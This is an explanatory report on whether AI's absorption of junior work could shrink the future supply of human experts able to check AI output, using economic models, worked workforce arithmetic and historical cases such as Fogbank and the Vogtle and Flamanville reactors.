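# The future supply of human experts able to check AI work

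## What checking expert work requires and how people learn to do it

In most professions, people learn to judge difficult work by first doing easier versions of it under supervision for years. AI systems now do a growing part of that easier work. If employers respond by training fewer newcomers, or by leaving them less to practise on, there could be too few people in ten or twenty years who can tell whether an AI system's work in law, medicine, software or science is right. Many safeguards depend on such people. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign competent people to oversee them, and some AI safety plans have staff audit what the systems produce.

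Verification means establishing whether work is correct and fit for its purpose, as distinct from producing it. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, tried to measure the difference by scoring all 19,265 task descriptions in O\*NET, the US government's database of what occupations involve. Gan defines execution as producing a first version and evaluation as judging whether that version is correct. In an audit of 200 tasks, the execution scores correlated 0.81 with the average of four human coders, though the coders disagreed a good deal with one another. The distinction is therefore real but not sharp, and surgeons and editors do both kinds of work throughout the day.

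Verification capacity is the ability of the people available to detect a specified kind of error, in the time allowed, without relying on the AI whose work they are checking. A hospital may have plenty of it for drug interactions and very little for mistakes in a genetic analysis. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use a similar definition and show how an organisation could test itself. It gives reviewers a set of cases, some with known errors, and records both the share of errors they catch and the share of sound work they wrongly reject. The second figure matters because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Gan and Gan combine the two in a standard index from signal detection theory:

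d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance along the bell curve. A reviewer scores zero if they reject half of the bad work and half of the good work. If they reject only 5% of the good work, they score 1.645 for catching half of the bad work and 2.926 for catching 90% of it.

Counting only reviewers can hide a shortage of the people who act on their reviews. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, which received 59.8% more papers in 2025 than in 2024 and more than doubled its number of reviewers. The number of area chairs, who reconcile conflicting reviews and help reach decisions, grew by only 31.9%, so each chair had about 14 papers to handle, up from fewer than 12.

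### Three ways to check a piece of work

The simplest check is to wait for the outcome. A doctor who prescribes a drug for high blood pressure can measure the pressure again a month later, and a nurse can do it just as well. This works where results come soon and a mistake does little damage in the meantime. It works badly for a scan that a doctor or an AI system has read as clear of cancer, because if the reading is wrong, the patient may miss the chance of early treatment before anyone finds out. A single outcome is also unreliable evidence, since some patients get worse under the right treatment.

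Software engineers rely heavily on mechanical tests. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, thousands of times a day if needed. Formal verification goes further by using a computer-checked argument to prove that a program or theorem satisfies a precisely written statement. Once somebody has written the statement, checking the proof requires no experience of the field. But the statement may leave out an important requirement. A payment program proven never to crash can still send money to the wrong account if the statement doesn't rule that out.

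For much legal work, neither method is available. One example is a clause that limits a supplier's liability in an unusual deal. No program can run it, and the outcome may be known only if the parties go to court years later, after the loss has happened. Somebody has to read the clause and know how courts have treated similar wording, what the client wants from the deal, and what a careful drafter would have included that is missing. This requires expert judgment, which takes an expert's time on every document.

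Only expert judgment depends directly on a supply of experts, because it takes an expert's time for each piece of work. Experts are also needed to decide which outcomes count and what tests should cover, but they do most of that work once, and others can then apply it any number of times. If AI multiplies the volume of contracts by ten, a test suite can check them all, but a partner has no more time to read them than before. In Gan and Gan's model, the sources of evidence add up, so good tests or quick outcomes reduce the human skill an organisation needs to detect a given share of errors. A profession with fast feedback could therefore lose many of its experts and still catch most errors. A shortage of experts is most worrying where outcomes are slow and tests cover little of what matters.

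### How junior work trains experts and pays for the training

Expert judgment is largely tacit knowledge, practical know-how that experts cannot fully write down and that others learn by working beside them. Novices acquire it through education, then junior work, then supervised practice, a route called the expert pipeline. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes this judgment to "productive struggle", in which early-career professionals wrestled with methods, data and cases and corrected their own errors. On this view, a tool that lets novices produce expert-looking work may also keep them from becoming experts. This argument rests on general research on active learning, and studies of doctors and programmers working with and without AI have only begun to test it.

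Somebody also has to pay for those years. The economist Gary Becker observed that firms have little reason to teach skills that are useful everywhere, because a rival can hire the worker away once they are trained. Trainees rarely have the money to buy the training themselves, and they cannot credibly promise to pay for it afterwards. Junior work, meaning the simple and closely supervised tasks given to newcomers, has covered the cost. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a first-year associate at a law firm. The firm bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for the associate's contract review. At 2,000 billable hours a year, that brings in $800,000 to $1.2 million, which covers the associate's salary and the partners' teaching time. The associate accepts lower pay than the work would justify and learns to recognize bad clauses by reviewing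 contracts.

Software that reviews the same contracts in minutes removes the revenue from that work but not the cost of teaching newcomers. It also raises the skill they need to be useful. Garicano calls this level of skill the supervision threshold, and it rises as AI improves. People below it compete with AI and cannot oversee it, while people above it can direct a great deal of machine output.

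Whether training stays worthwhile also depends on how much more productive AI makes fully trained people. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models both effects. AI raises the floor, because an employer gains nothing from a novice's labour until the novice knows enough to outperform the machine. It may also raise the ceiling, which is the output of a fully trained graduate. The paper calls the ratio of ceiling to floor the expertise leverage ratio. If the ratio exceeds Euler's number e (about 2.718), training in the model takes a fixed length of time and is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below e, that guarantee no longer holds. The senior has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could, but would not necessarily, cause whole careers to collapse. An earlier version of the paper took AI's standalone output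 as the floor. By that measure, if AI alone produces work worth $100,000 a year, the guarantee holds once a graduate using AI produces more than about $272,000. Rayo says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that what matters is whether the floor or the ceiling is growing faster. However, the result concerns the trainer's profit, and a profitable apprenticeship could still produce graduates who miss the AI's mistakes.

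American law firms have not abandoned the bargain so far. A record 84.6% of 2025 law graduates found full-time, long-term jobs that require or anticipate bar admission, Yona reports from the National Association for Law Placement's annual survey. But the class was smaller, and private practice hired 19,869 graduates, over 940 fewer than the year before, according to FindLaw, a legal information site. The largest firms made the largest cuts, according to the Law School Admission Council. Above the Law, a legal news site, cites a report by Citigroup and Hildebrandt Consulting in which most firms planned to favor experienced associates from other firms over new graduates through 2027. This is Becker's problem in practice, since each firm hopes to hire people whose experience another firm has paid for, and not every firm can do that at once.

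The evidence on junior hiring across the economy is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, use records from the American payroll company ADP. They find that by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no such gap, and the shortfall comes mainly from reduced hiring. The researchers call the pattern descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, find a relative fall of about 16% in US public data, but the same method gives falls of about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18%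 after the 2008–09 recession, long before generative AI. In those earlier episodes, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, which does not seem to have happened this time. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official employment records. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use cut early-career jobs no more than other workplaces did. Their data end in December 2024. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, suggest that 2026 may be the first year with enough AI use at work for an effect to show, and they found no significant rise in unemployment among recent US graduates that summer. Together, the studies make it fairly likely that young people are finding exposed occupations harder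 to enter, but they leave open how much of this is due to AI.

Counting junior jobs doesn't measure whether juniors are learning to check work, because a firm can keep its associates but have them just forward AI drafts. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) makes a related point with a model in which technology changes which experts take on which novices. As a result, the next generation can inherit different expertise even if total entry-level employment stays the same.

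### The argument in five premises

The argument that there will be a shortage of checkers depends on five premises all holding for the same profession, so it is weaker than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about 33%.

1. Junior work forms checkers. People learn to recognise bad work largely by producing simpler work and having a senior correct it. The training bargain itself gives a reason for doubt: employers who take their payment in labour gain by stretching the apprenticeship, so some of those years may have taught very little.

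2. AI reduces that work, either through fewer junior posts or through posts with less practice in them. Against this, the fall in young workers' employment resembles the falls after two earlier recessions, and in Denmark it was no steeper where employers had taken up AI.

3. Nothing adequate replaces junior work as training. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call the break in apprenticeship the "Missing Junior Loop", but they also expect practice on AI simulations to shorten the road to mastery. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice beat traditional clinical training for specific skills; whether designed exercises can reproduce the range of cases that routine work brings is something they would test task by task.

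4. People will still need expert judgment when the shortfall arrives. That date may be some way off, since a thinner intake of juniors reduces the number of experts only after a lag (a prediction that Gan describes as untested). By then AI systems and proof checkers may verify most work better than people can. Catalini and colleagues reply that AI systems checking other AI systems share blind spots and so create false confidence.

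5. The shortfall will not correct itself in time. An economist's natural objection is that scarce experts command higher pay, which attracts entrants and gives firms a reason to train them. How well this works depends on the time to competence, the years between starting training and being able to judge work without supervision, and on whether anyone notices the scarcity early enough. Gan and Gan's simulation shows how it could stay hidden. With their most informative automated checker, an organisation catches 99.3% of errors, against 86.8% with the least informative one. It also stops paying for routine practice, and when the checker fails its staff at first catch 21.5% of errors, against 75.0% in the organisation with the weaker tool. The organisation in the simulation bears the full cost of its mistakes and foresees the loss of skill, so neither carelessness nor shifted blame explains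 the result. Retraining begins at once, and after ten periods the gap has narrowed to 6 percentage points. These are outputs of a model with assumed rates of forgetting and learning, and a period in it could stand for a month or for a year.

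## How fewer juniors now become fewer experts later

Whether a shortage of checkers would correct itself in time depends first on how long a cut in training takes to show. The arithmetic is the same as for any population that people enter and leave. Next year's experts are this year's experts who stay, plus the people who qualify during the year:

E(t+1) = (1 − x) · E(t) + Q(t)

Here E(t) is the number of experts at the start of year t, x is the share who leave during the year, and Q(t) is the number who qualify during it. Qualifying means becoming able to judge work without supervision, which may happen well before or after a person gets a licence. If training takes eight years and nobody drops out, Q(t) equals the number of juniors employers hired eight years earlier.

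A hypothetical profession has 1,000 experts, and its juniors train for eight years. Each year 4% of the experts leave and 40 juniors qualify, so the total stays the same. Employers then halve their intake to 20 juniors a year for eight years before restoring it. The profession still has 1,000 experts in year 8, because everyone who has qualified by then began training before the cut. The total falls to 980 in year 9 and reaches its lowest point, 861, in year 16. The cut kept 160 people from qualifying, but about 21 of them would have left by then, so the shortfall is 139 experts.

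By year 16 intake has been back to normal for eight years, so the problem would not show up in hiring figures. Recovery is slow. With 40 people qualifying each year, the gap shrinks by only 4% a year, and half of it remains 17 years later, in year 33. To close it by year 24, employers would have to take on about 36% more juniors than usual from year 8 onwards, before the number of experts has begun to fall. If they never restore the intake, the number of experts gradually falls towards 500, where the 4% who leave each year would equal the 20 who qualify.

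In the example, every expert is equally likely to leave. In a real profession, older experts are more likely to leave, so a profession whose experts are mostly close to sixty would lose them faster than in the example, however many juniors it hired.

### How many experts the work needs

A fall in the number of experts is a shortage only if the work still needs them. The need depends on how much work requires an expert's judgment and how long each check takes. If AI triples the volume of that work and halves the time per check, the need rises by half. The table compares the number of experts in the example with three levels of need.

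| Year | Experts | If the work needs 1,000 | If it needs 500 | If it needs 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 | 0 | 500 spare | 500 short |
| 12 | 925 | 75 short | 425 spare | 575 short |
| 16 | 861 | 139 short | 361 spare | 639 short |
| 24 | 900 | 100 short | 400 spare | 600 short |
| 33 | 930 | 70 short | 430 spare | 570 short |

If AI halves the need for checkers, the cut in training never causes a shortage. Even a 14% fall in need would prevent one. If the need rises by half, the profession is 500 experts short before the first small cohort arrives, and the cut in training adds at most 139 to that shortage. Restoring the old intake would not help much, because maintaining 1,500 experts takes 60 newly qualified people a year. Forecasts of a shortage therefore depend more on how much checking AI creates or removes than on the exact size of the fall in junior hiring, and the change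 in demand is harder to predict than the fall in hiring.

### Why junior hiring can swing

The worked example takes the cut in hiring as given, whereas *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which firms choose it. Each firm has a fixed number of tasks. A senior completes more of them per period than a junior, and a junior who works has a fixed chance, q, of becoming a senior in the next period. Both groups leave at fixed rates. The number of seniors follows the flow equation, and juniors do the tasks that seniors cannot cover.

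In the long run, the people entering the senior group must match those leaving it, which fixes the ratio of juniors to seniors:

juniors per senior = x / [q · (1 − y)]

Here x is the share of seniors who leave each period and y is the share of juniors who leave. If each year 4% of seniors leave, one in eight juniors qualifies and no juniors drop out, the ratio of juniors to seniors is 0.32, which matches the 320 trainees and 1,000 experts in the worked example. Productivity does not appear in the formula, so a tool that makes people more productive leaves the ratio unchanged in the long run, although the firm ends up with fewer juniors and fewer seniors.

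Hiring can swing down and up on the way to that point. Suppose AI makes everyone more productive, and seniors most of all. The firm still has the seniors it promoted in earlier years, and they can now do most of the work, so it hires few juniors. In the next period it has few people to promote while seniors keep leaving. If the number of seniors falls far enough, the firm hires many juniors to fill the gap. Those juniors later become a surplus of seniors, and hiring drops again.

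One of the paper's illustrations starts with a firm of about 41 seniors and 43 juniors, where AI then raises a senior's output by 73% and a junior's by 2%. Under the paper's equations, the number of juniors immediately falls to less than one. One period later the firm has 24 seniors and 40 juniors, then 30 seniors and 26 juniors, and it settles at about 29 seniors and 30 juniors. Friebel and colleagues call the people who enter the labour market during this hiring freeze the "lost cohort". They find hardly any jobs where they can learn, while the next cohort benefits from the shortage of seniors that the freeze created.

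A tool that speeds up learning, by contrast, doesn't change employment at first. One period later, more juniors than usual have become seniors, so the firm needs fewer new juniors. Faster learning is the only kind of change in the model that permanently lowers the ratio of juniors to seniors, turning what the researchers call a pyramid into a diamond. It can also make the numbers of juniors and seniors swing before they settle. In another of the researchers' illustrations, the chance of qualifying jumps from 10% to 95% per period, and the firm goes from 11 seniors and 81 juniors to 52 seniors and 7 juniors before settling at about 39 seniors and 30 juniors. A firm with few juniors may therefore be failing to train enough future experts, or it may be training them very efficiently.

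In the model, hiring swings up and down after a productivity shock only if a senior produces more than (1 − x) / [q · (1 − y)] times as much as a junior. With the worked example's yearly figures, that multiple is about 7.7, which is a very large difference. In the paper's illustration, 41% of seniors leave each period. At 4% a year that takes about 13 years, so one swing would last decades. However, the model gives juniors the same chance of qualifying in every period, and a fixed delay of several years between hiring and qualifying, as in medicine, tends to make overshooting more likely.

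The model is less informative about checking than about hiring. In its basic version, seniors and juniors are perfect substitutes, so a firm that is short of seniors can always finish its work by adding juniors. In checking, adding juniors does not help if none of them can see the error. In one extension, the two groups complement each other and seniors' relative pay rises when they are scarce, but extra juniors can still make up for missing seniors at a higher cost. In another, cheaper work attracts new customers. If demand responds strongly enough, junior hiring rises first and the freeze comes later, when the large cohort has become senior.

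Friebel and colleagues also compare the model with US job advertisements from 2018 to 2025, including about 618,000 from 55 technology firms and 1.16 million from 605 finance firms. After 2022, more firms in both sectors advertised no junior jobs or cut such advertisements to a fifth or less of their recent level. The ratio of junior to senior advertisements also fell, which the researchers interpret as suggesting faster learning. That interpretation is weak because the first stage of a productivity shock would also lower the ratio, and three years is too short to tell a temporary fall from a permanent one. Interest rates also rose steeply in 2022, and the researchers call their evidence descriptive.

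### When novices learn from weaker experts

The flow equation counts experts and ignores how good they are. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, by the economist Enrique Ide, concerns the second matter. Its model has overlapping generations: people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each expert runs a project made up of routine tasks, which novices or machines carry out, and a novice acquires exactly the skill of the expert they work for. Only the best experts end up running projects. Since each of them trains more than one novice, their skills spread and output grows from one generation to the next:

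growth factor per generation = ℓ^θ

When machines take over some entry-level tasks, each top expert needs fewer novices. As long as each still needs more than one, the displaced novices find work with less skilled experts, who can now hire enough staff to run their own projects. Output jumps because machines do the routine tasks better and more experts are active. But the next generation learns from weaker teachers, so growth slows permanently.

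With the values Ide uses to illustrate the effect, ℓ falls from 1.7 to 1.2 and output immediately rises by about 68%. Growth per generation then drops from about 30% to about 10%, and after three generations output is back to what it would have been without the machines. Skill keeps rising, but more slowly, so experts in the model end up less skilled than they could have been. This is a milder outcome than losing the ability to check AI work.

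Top experts automate too much in this model because novices have only their labour to offer, so the most they can do to get a junior position is work unpaid. The experts therefore ignore part of the future value of these positions. Whether society is worse off overall depends on how much weight it gives to later generations.

Ide does not fully fit the model to data. In a July 2025 version, Ide estimated that automating 5% to 30% of entry-level tasks would lower US growth by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year. The current version instead calculates how far ℓ would have to fall to wipe out AI's one-off gains within a generation. The required fall is 2.3% if AI raises output by 1.18%, and 19.8% if AI raises output by 11.67%. As a check, Ide puts the ratio of workers to first-level managers in US firms into the growth formula. The ratio was 1.56 in 1990 and 1.31 in 2010, which gives growth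 of 1.02% and 0.62% a year, compared with an actual rate of 1.56% since 1990. The results are plausible in size, but the ratio fell by 16% before generative AI existed, and managers do not necessarily teach the workers they manage.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that machines do not let top experts take on more projects. If they do, the best experts may train more novices in total, even with fewer on each project, and the result reverses. The direct evidence is thin. Ide cites press reports of graduates moving to smaller firms, and says that systematic data on where displaced juniors end up are scarce. The evidence that proximity to experts matters is better. Ide describes a study of a large American company in which young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

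### The missing junior loop

Catalini and colleagues make a stronger claim, that automating junior work "destroys our capacity to build future verifiers". Their model tracks a stock of human experience, S, which grows through learning and shrinks at a constant rate:

change in S = δ · (education)^γ · (work + σ · simulation)^(1−γ) − d · S

Education, work and simulation are measured in hours. Both γ and σ lie between 0 and 1. γ is the weight of theory relative to practice, and σ is how much an hour of simulated practice teaches compared with an hour of real work. The constants δ and d set the speed of learning and of loss.

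The equation multiplies education by practice, so neither builds expertise without the other. If machines become cheaper than people at routine work, firms cut junior work hours towards zero. Without simulation, learning then stops no matter how much people study, and the stock of experience decays. At 4% a year, half would be gone after 17 years.

The predicted collapse follows from the researchers' assumption that education and practice multiply. They also state, without an estimate, that γ is well below one in many high-stakes tasks. If study alone could teach a person something about judging work, removing practice would slow the growth of expertise but not stop it. The predicted loss is also much smaller if some junior work survives. Halving practice cuts learning by 38% when γ is 0.3 and by 19% when γ is 0.7.

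Simulation can offset the loss, but the number of hours needed depends on σ, which is how much an hour of simulation teaches relative to an hour of work. If σ is one half, it takes twenty hours of simulation to replace ten hours of work. Somebody must also pay for those hours, since simulated contracts bring in no fees. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to create practice environments that teach better than ordinary work, but their equation caps σ at one, which rules this out. Neither they nor the other modellers measure σ.

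### What could close the gap

Higher pay for scarce experts should attract trainees, but in the worked example the shortage is slow to appear. The number of experts does not fall 5% below normal until year 11, and anyone who starts training then qualifies in year 19. The response can also create a surplus. If high pay raises intake from 40 to 60 in year 11 and keeps it there until the shortage ends in year 25, eight large cohorts are still in training when it ends. By year 33 the profession has 1,148 experts, a surplus bigger than the original shortage. This assumes that trainees look only at current pay. If they foresaw the surplus, fewer would enter and it would be smaller.

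Pay may not rise if employers respond to a shortage of reviewers by checking less. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, points out that fewer juniors now mean fewer evaluators later, which raises the cost of each check. In Cao's model, an evaluator inspects work only if the inspection costs less than its reliability multiplied by the difference in value between good and poor work. If an inspection is 50% reliable and the difference is $1,000, it is worth at most $500, so the buyer stops using reviewers if scarcity raises their fee to $600. Cao's model is about distinguishing work that rests on long human learning from cheap imitations, but the same reasoning applies to finding errors. A shortage could then lead to unchecked work without creating unfilled posts or raising pay enough to attract trainees. Law and medicine are partly protected,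 because the penalties for missing an error make checks worth more.

Later retirement eases a shortage of experts much faster than training does. If the share of experts who leave each year falls from 4% to 3% when the small cohorts begin to arrive, the number of experts falls to a low of 928 instead of 861. At 2% the number does not fall, since 20 leave and 20 qualify each year. This only delays the losses, because people who postpone retirement still retire eventually, possibly all at once. But if experts come to dislike reviewing machine output all day and 5% leave each year, the low is 798. Friebel and colleagues hold these rates fixed but acknowledge that AI could change them.

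AI that speeds up learning would help more than anything else on this list. If juniors who start from year 8 need five years of training instead of eight, the low point is 908, in year 13, and by year 16 the gap is only 24. But it is hard to tell whether learning has become faster. A junior with an AI tool may produce good work sooner without being able to judge it any sooner. An employer that mistakes faster work for faster learning will hire fewer juniors because it believes experts are on their way.

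In the model of Friebel and colleagues, managers correctly foresee the shortage but still freeze hiring rather than train more people in advance, even when seniors promoted from within are more productive than outsiders. As in Becker's argument, the firm gains only from skills that are useful nowhere else, and that gain is smaller than an extra junior's wage. Better forecasts would therefore not be enough unless someone who benefits from the general supply of experts, such as a professional body or a government, shares the cost of training.

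### Measuring the quantities

All these results depend on numbers that researchers could estimate, though mostly with data that few professions collect.

| Quantity | Data that would estimate it |
|---|---|
| Share of experts and juniors who leave each year | Licence registers and payroll records, broken down by age |
| Number who become able to judge work alone | Tests on work with known errors, given to each cohort |
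| Time to competence with and without AI | Trials that assign juniors to each kind of training and later test them without AI |
| Experts needed | Volume of work, share that needs an expert, and minutes per check at a set rate of detection |
| Senior output relative to junior output | Errors found per hour, by years of experience |
| Novices per top expert | Records of who supervised whom, linked to later performance |
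| Value of simulated practice, σ | Hours of simulation and of real cases needed to reach the same test score |
| Weight of theory against practice, γ | Test scores from programmes with different mixes of study and casework |

Medicine and law have registers that show how many people enter and leave. Most software engineers need no licence, so the number of experts in that field depends on how "expert" is defined. Figures on learning take the longest to obtain. A full trial of an eight-year training route that started in 2026 would not produce results until 2034, and eight cohorts would have begun training before the results were known. Tests after one or two years could give an earlier warning, provided they measure whether juniors can find errors and not just how much work they produce.

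## Nuclear weapons materials, reactors and COBOL: expertise that ran out

Several fields have already had a cut like the one in the worked example, for reasons unrelated to AI. American nuclear weapons plants stopped making a material that they later needed again. The United States and France went many years without starting a reactor, and universities largely stopped teaching COBOL, which governments and banks still depend on.

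### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for the US Navy's Trident missiles. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, outside experts think it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid, which sits between the weapon's two stages. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee finished the last W76 in 1989 and then closed the production line because nobody needed any more.

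In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed fresh Fogbank. It had kept few records of the manufacturing process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Y-12 had dismantled the production plant except for a small pilot line. These details come from *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office for Congress.

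The NNSA ranked Fogbank among the programme's highest risks from the start. It planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise on the pilot line in the meantime, and consider a substitute, but it did little of this on time. The plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. The pilot line ran out of money in 2003 because other warheads had priority, and got some back in 2004. The NNSA dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests and partly because the agency was confident it could make Fogbank again. The agency had itself warned, in a review of an earlier warhead programme, that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

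In March 2007 the NNSA found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the overrun at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians on standby. Some accounts give a total of $92 million because they count the substitute twice. The $69 million was about 2% of the $3.1 billion the NNSA then expected the W76 programme to cost, but it excludes what the agency had always planned to spend on the new plant.

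The technical cause was that engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records, and the result was purer than the original material. The warhead needed the old level of impurity, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed its nuclear components, explained in its own journal in 2009, as The War Zone recounts. The original makers had never specified or controlled the impurity. Once the new team understood its role, they added it deliberately and monitored the amount.

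More complete records would not have contained this fact, because nobody knew it. The retired staff could not have explained it either, though they might have reproduced the impurity by working as they always had. An unbroken production line would have kept the impurity in the material even if nobody understood why. The people who tested the new batches could still tell that something was wrong, so the NNSA had lost the ability to make Fogbank but kept at least some ability to check it. This makes the case weaker evidence for a shortage of checkers than its fame suggests.

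Critics also dispute how much the missing expertise mattered. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which favours reducing nuclear arsenals, read the audit as a record of terrible management, not technical decline. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that the NNSA only had to give the work some emphasis. The audit supports this view in that the plant's one-year delay almost exactly matches the programme's. But the NNSA needed two years of relearning only because the people and the plant were gone. The plant was also the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, and GAO thought that lack of recent building experience made trouble more likely. Good management could probably have recovered the lost knowledge on schedule if it had started early.

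The same audit describes a clearer failure of checking. While refurbishing another weapon, the B61 bomb, the NNSA departed substantially from the agreed test plan. The Air Force officer responsible for oversight did not raise the alarm because, according to Air Force officials, he lacked the technical and managerial expertise. This was nominal sign-off, meaning approval by someone without the skill, time, information or authority to find and correct errors. Reviewers at Lawrence Livermore, a second weapons laboratory, recommended more tests before production, and the Air Force eventually did too. The NNSA went ahead anyway, agreeing to further tests that it would finish only after the refurbished bombs were back in the stockpile. Training more experts would have solved the officer's lack of skill, but not the lack of power that kept Livermore and the Air Force from stopping the work.

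### Can weapons design be forgotten?

In the mid-1990s, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the much broader claim that nuclear weapons design depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that a break of perhaps two generations could "uninvent" the bomb. A country could still build one afterwards, but it would have to reinvent much of the craft. Their argument appears in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

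Researchers interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. Designers used programs of up to a million lines of code to simulate explosions, but insisted that the programs left out important physics and that experienced people had to judge when to trust them. A new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried to write the knowledge down in a classified textbook but gave up.

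Mackenzie and Spinardi's other evidence, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, is historical. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory in 1942 provided for 18 scientists with 20 assistants, since the physicists thought the bomb would be easy to design once they had the fuel. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb, but copying it still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. They acknowledge that producing plutonium in a country devastated by war took a massive effort, so the four years do not measure the effect of missing know-how alone. They also concede that a later builder would know the task was possible, could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power, and might find a simpler route to a crude weapon.

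Their account of how designers acquired judgment is more useful here than the claim about uninvention. Factories asked the laboratories about parts with a nick or scratch, and designers decided whether the flaw mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each weapon system. Younger designers took their simulations to senior colleagues for review. Nuclear tests then showed how good the predictions were, and designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield fell within 25% of it.

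The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, so later designers have had the reviews and simulations but no test results. Designers who wanted testing to continue had an interest in stressing how much they learned from it. Simulations have since filled some of the gap. GAO found that they improved enough between 2001 and 2007 for the laboratories to seriously consider the Fogbank substitute, which earlier simulations had not justified. Without tests, it is difficult to establish how reliable judgment trained mainly on simulations would be for a new design.

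### Reactors after a long gap

Vogtle 3 and 4, two reactors in Georgia, were the first new American nuclear project in decades. Construction began in 2009, and the owners expected to finish by 2017 for about $14 billion, according to Inside Climate News' *Two Years After Completion, Plant Vogtle Still Looms Over the Nuclear Debate*. The reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024. Fortune (2023) put the total at nearly $35 billion, including $3.7 billion that the parent company of Westinghouse, the reactors' designer, paid to get out of a fixed-price guarantee.

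The Department of Energy's *Advanced Nuclear Pathways to Commercial Liftoff* (2023) names a shortage of experienced labour among the root causes of the problems at Vogtle, which people often cite as proof of what happens when a country loses the skills to build. The other causes it lists are an incomplete design, a schedule with too little detail, poor quality assurance, poor risk assessment, a design that was hard to build, and COVID-19. The department does not say how much each contributed, and the causes are hard to separate. At times between 40% and 80% of components failed their tests, according to Reuters Events' *Vogtle’s troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus*, and a crew may have to redo work because it lacks experience or because the drawings have changed.

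In the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023), independent monitors working for the commission's staff attribute about $4 billion of the overrun to imprudent management. This cost growth came after 2018, on top of an approved $17.1 billion. These figures exclude financing, which is one reason they are far below the totals in the press. The first reactor started 20 months after its approved date, and the monitors expected the second to be 16 months late. The company attributed at most four months of delay to COVID-19.

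The monitors had also judged in June 2018 that the approved dates were unachievable and that March 2023 and March 2024 were more realistic. They were off by four months for one reactor and one month for the other. So at least a few people who had reviewed similar projects could still assess the schedule accurately, but the managers kept to a plan those people had told them would fail.

A comparison with China helps to separate the effect of lost skills from the difficulty of a new design. China had been building reactors continuously when it started the same Westinghouse model at Sanmen, yet the first unit there was still years late. It took a little over nine years from first concrete to commercial operation, against a little over ten for Vogtle 3. This suggests that the new design explains much of the delay. The comparison is weaker evidence about cost, but American reactors also became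 far more expensive between 1976 and 1987, when the industry was still building, mostly because of indirect costs such as engineering and supervision.

Électricité de France (EDF), the French state utility, began building Flamanville 3 in December 2007 and planned to finish in 2012 for €3.3 billion. EDF connected the reactor to the grid in December 2024. Its construction cost had risen to €13.2 billion in 2015 prices, and financing adds several billion more. Construction of two reactors of the same type at Taishan in China began two years after Flamanville's, and they started running in 2018 and 2019.

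Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker Peugeot, reviewed the project for EDF and the French government in 2019. He found a general loss of skills, because France had not started building a reactor since Civaux 2 in 1991. He also found that the first cost and schedule estimates were unrealistic, the design studies were far from complete when work began, project management was weak, and new rules on pressure equipment had added work. Like the American department, he did not say how much each cause contributed to the overrun.

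The faulty welds come closest to showing how much lost skill cost. In 2019 the French nuclear regulator ordered EDF to redo eight welds in the main steam pipes, which were by then very hard to reach, and EDF raised its cost estimate by €1.5 billion, roughly 15% of the whole overrun. Poor craftsmanship doesn't account for all of this sum, because the companies that made the welds had not received the stricter quality requirements that applied to them. Other errors by inexperienced people contributed to the general delay but aren't counted separately, so the share of the overrun caused by lost skill could be higher or lower than 15%.

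If French experts had left at the flow equation's rate of 4% a year, 52% of those working in 1991 would still have been at work 16 years later. The actual loss was probably greater, because construction crews disperse as soon as a site closes. French officials foresaw this, and preserving skills was one of the stated reasons for building Flamanville. Old documents were little help to either country because both were building new designs whose drawings were unfinished. Operating skills never lapsed in the same way, because existing plants kept running and their operators had to practise to keep their licences.

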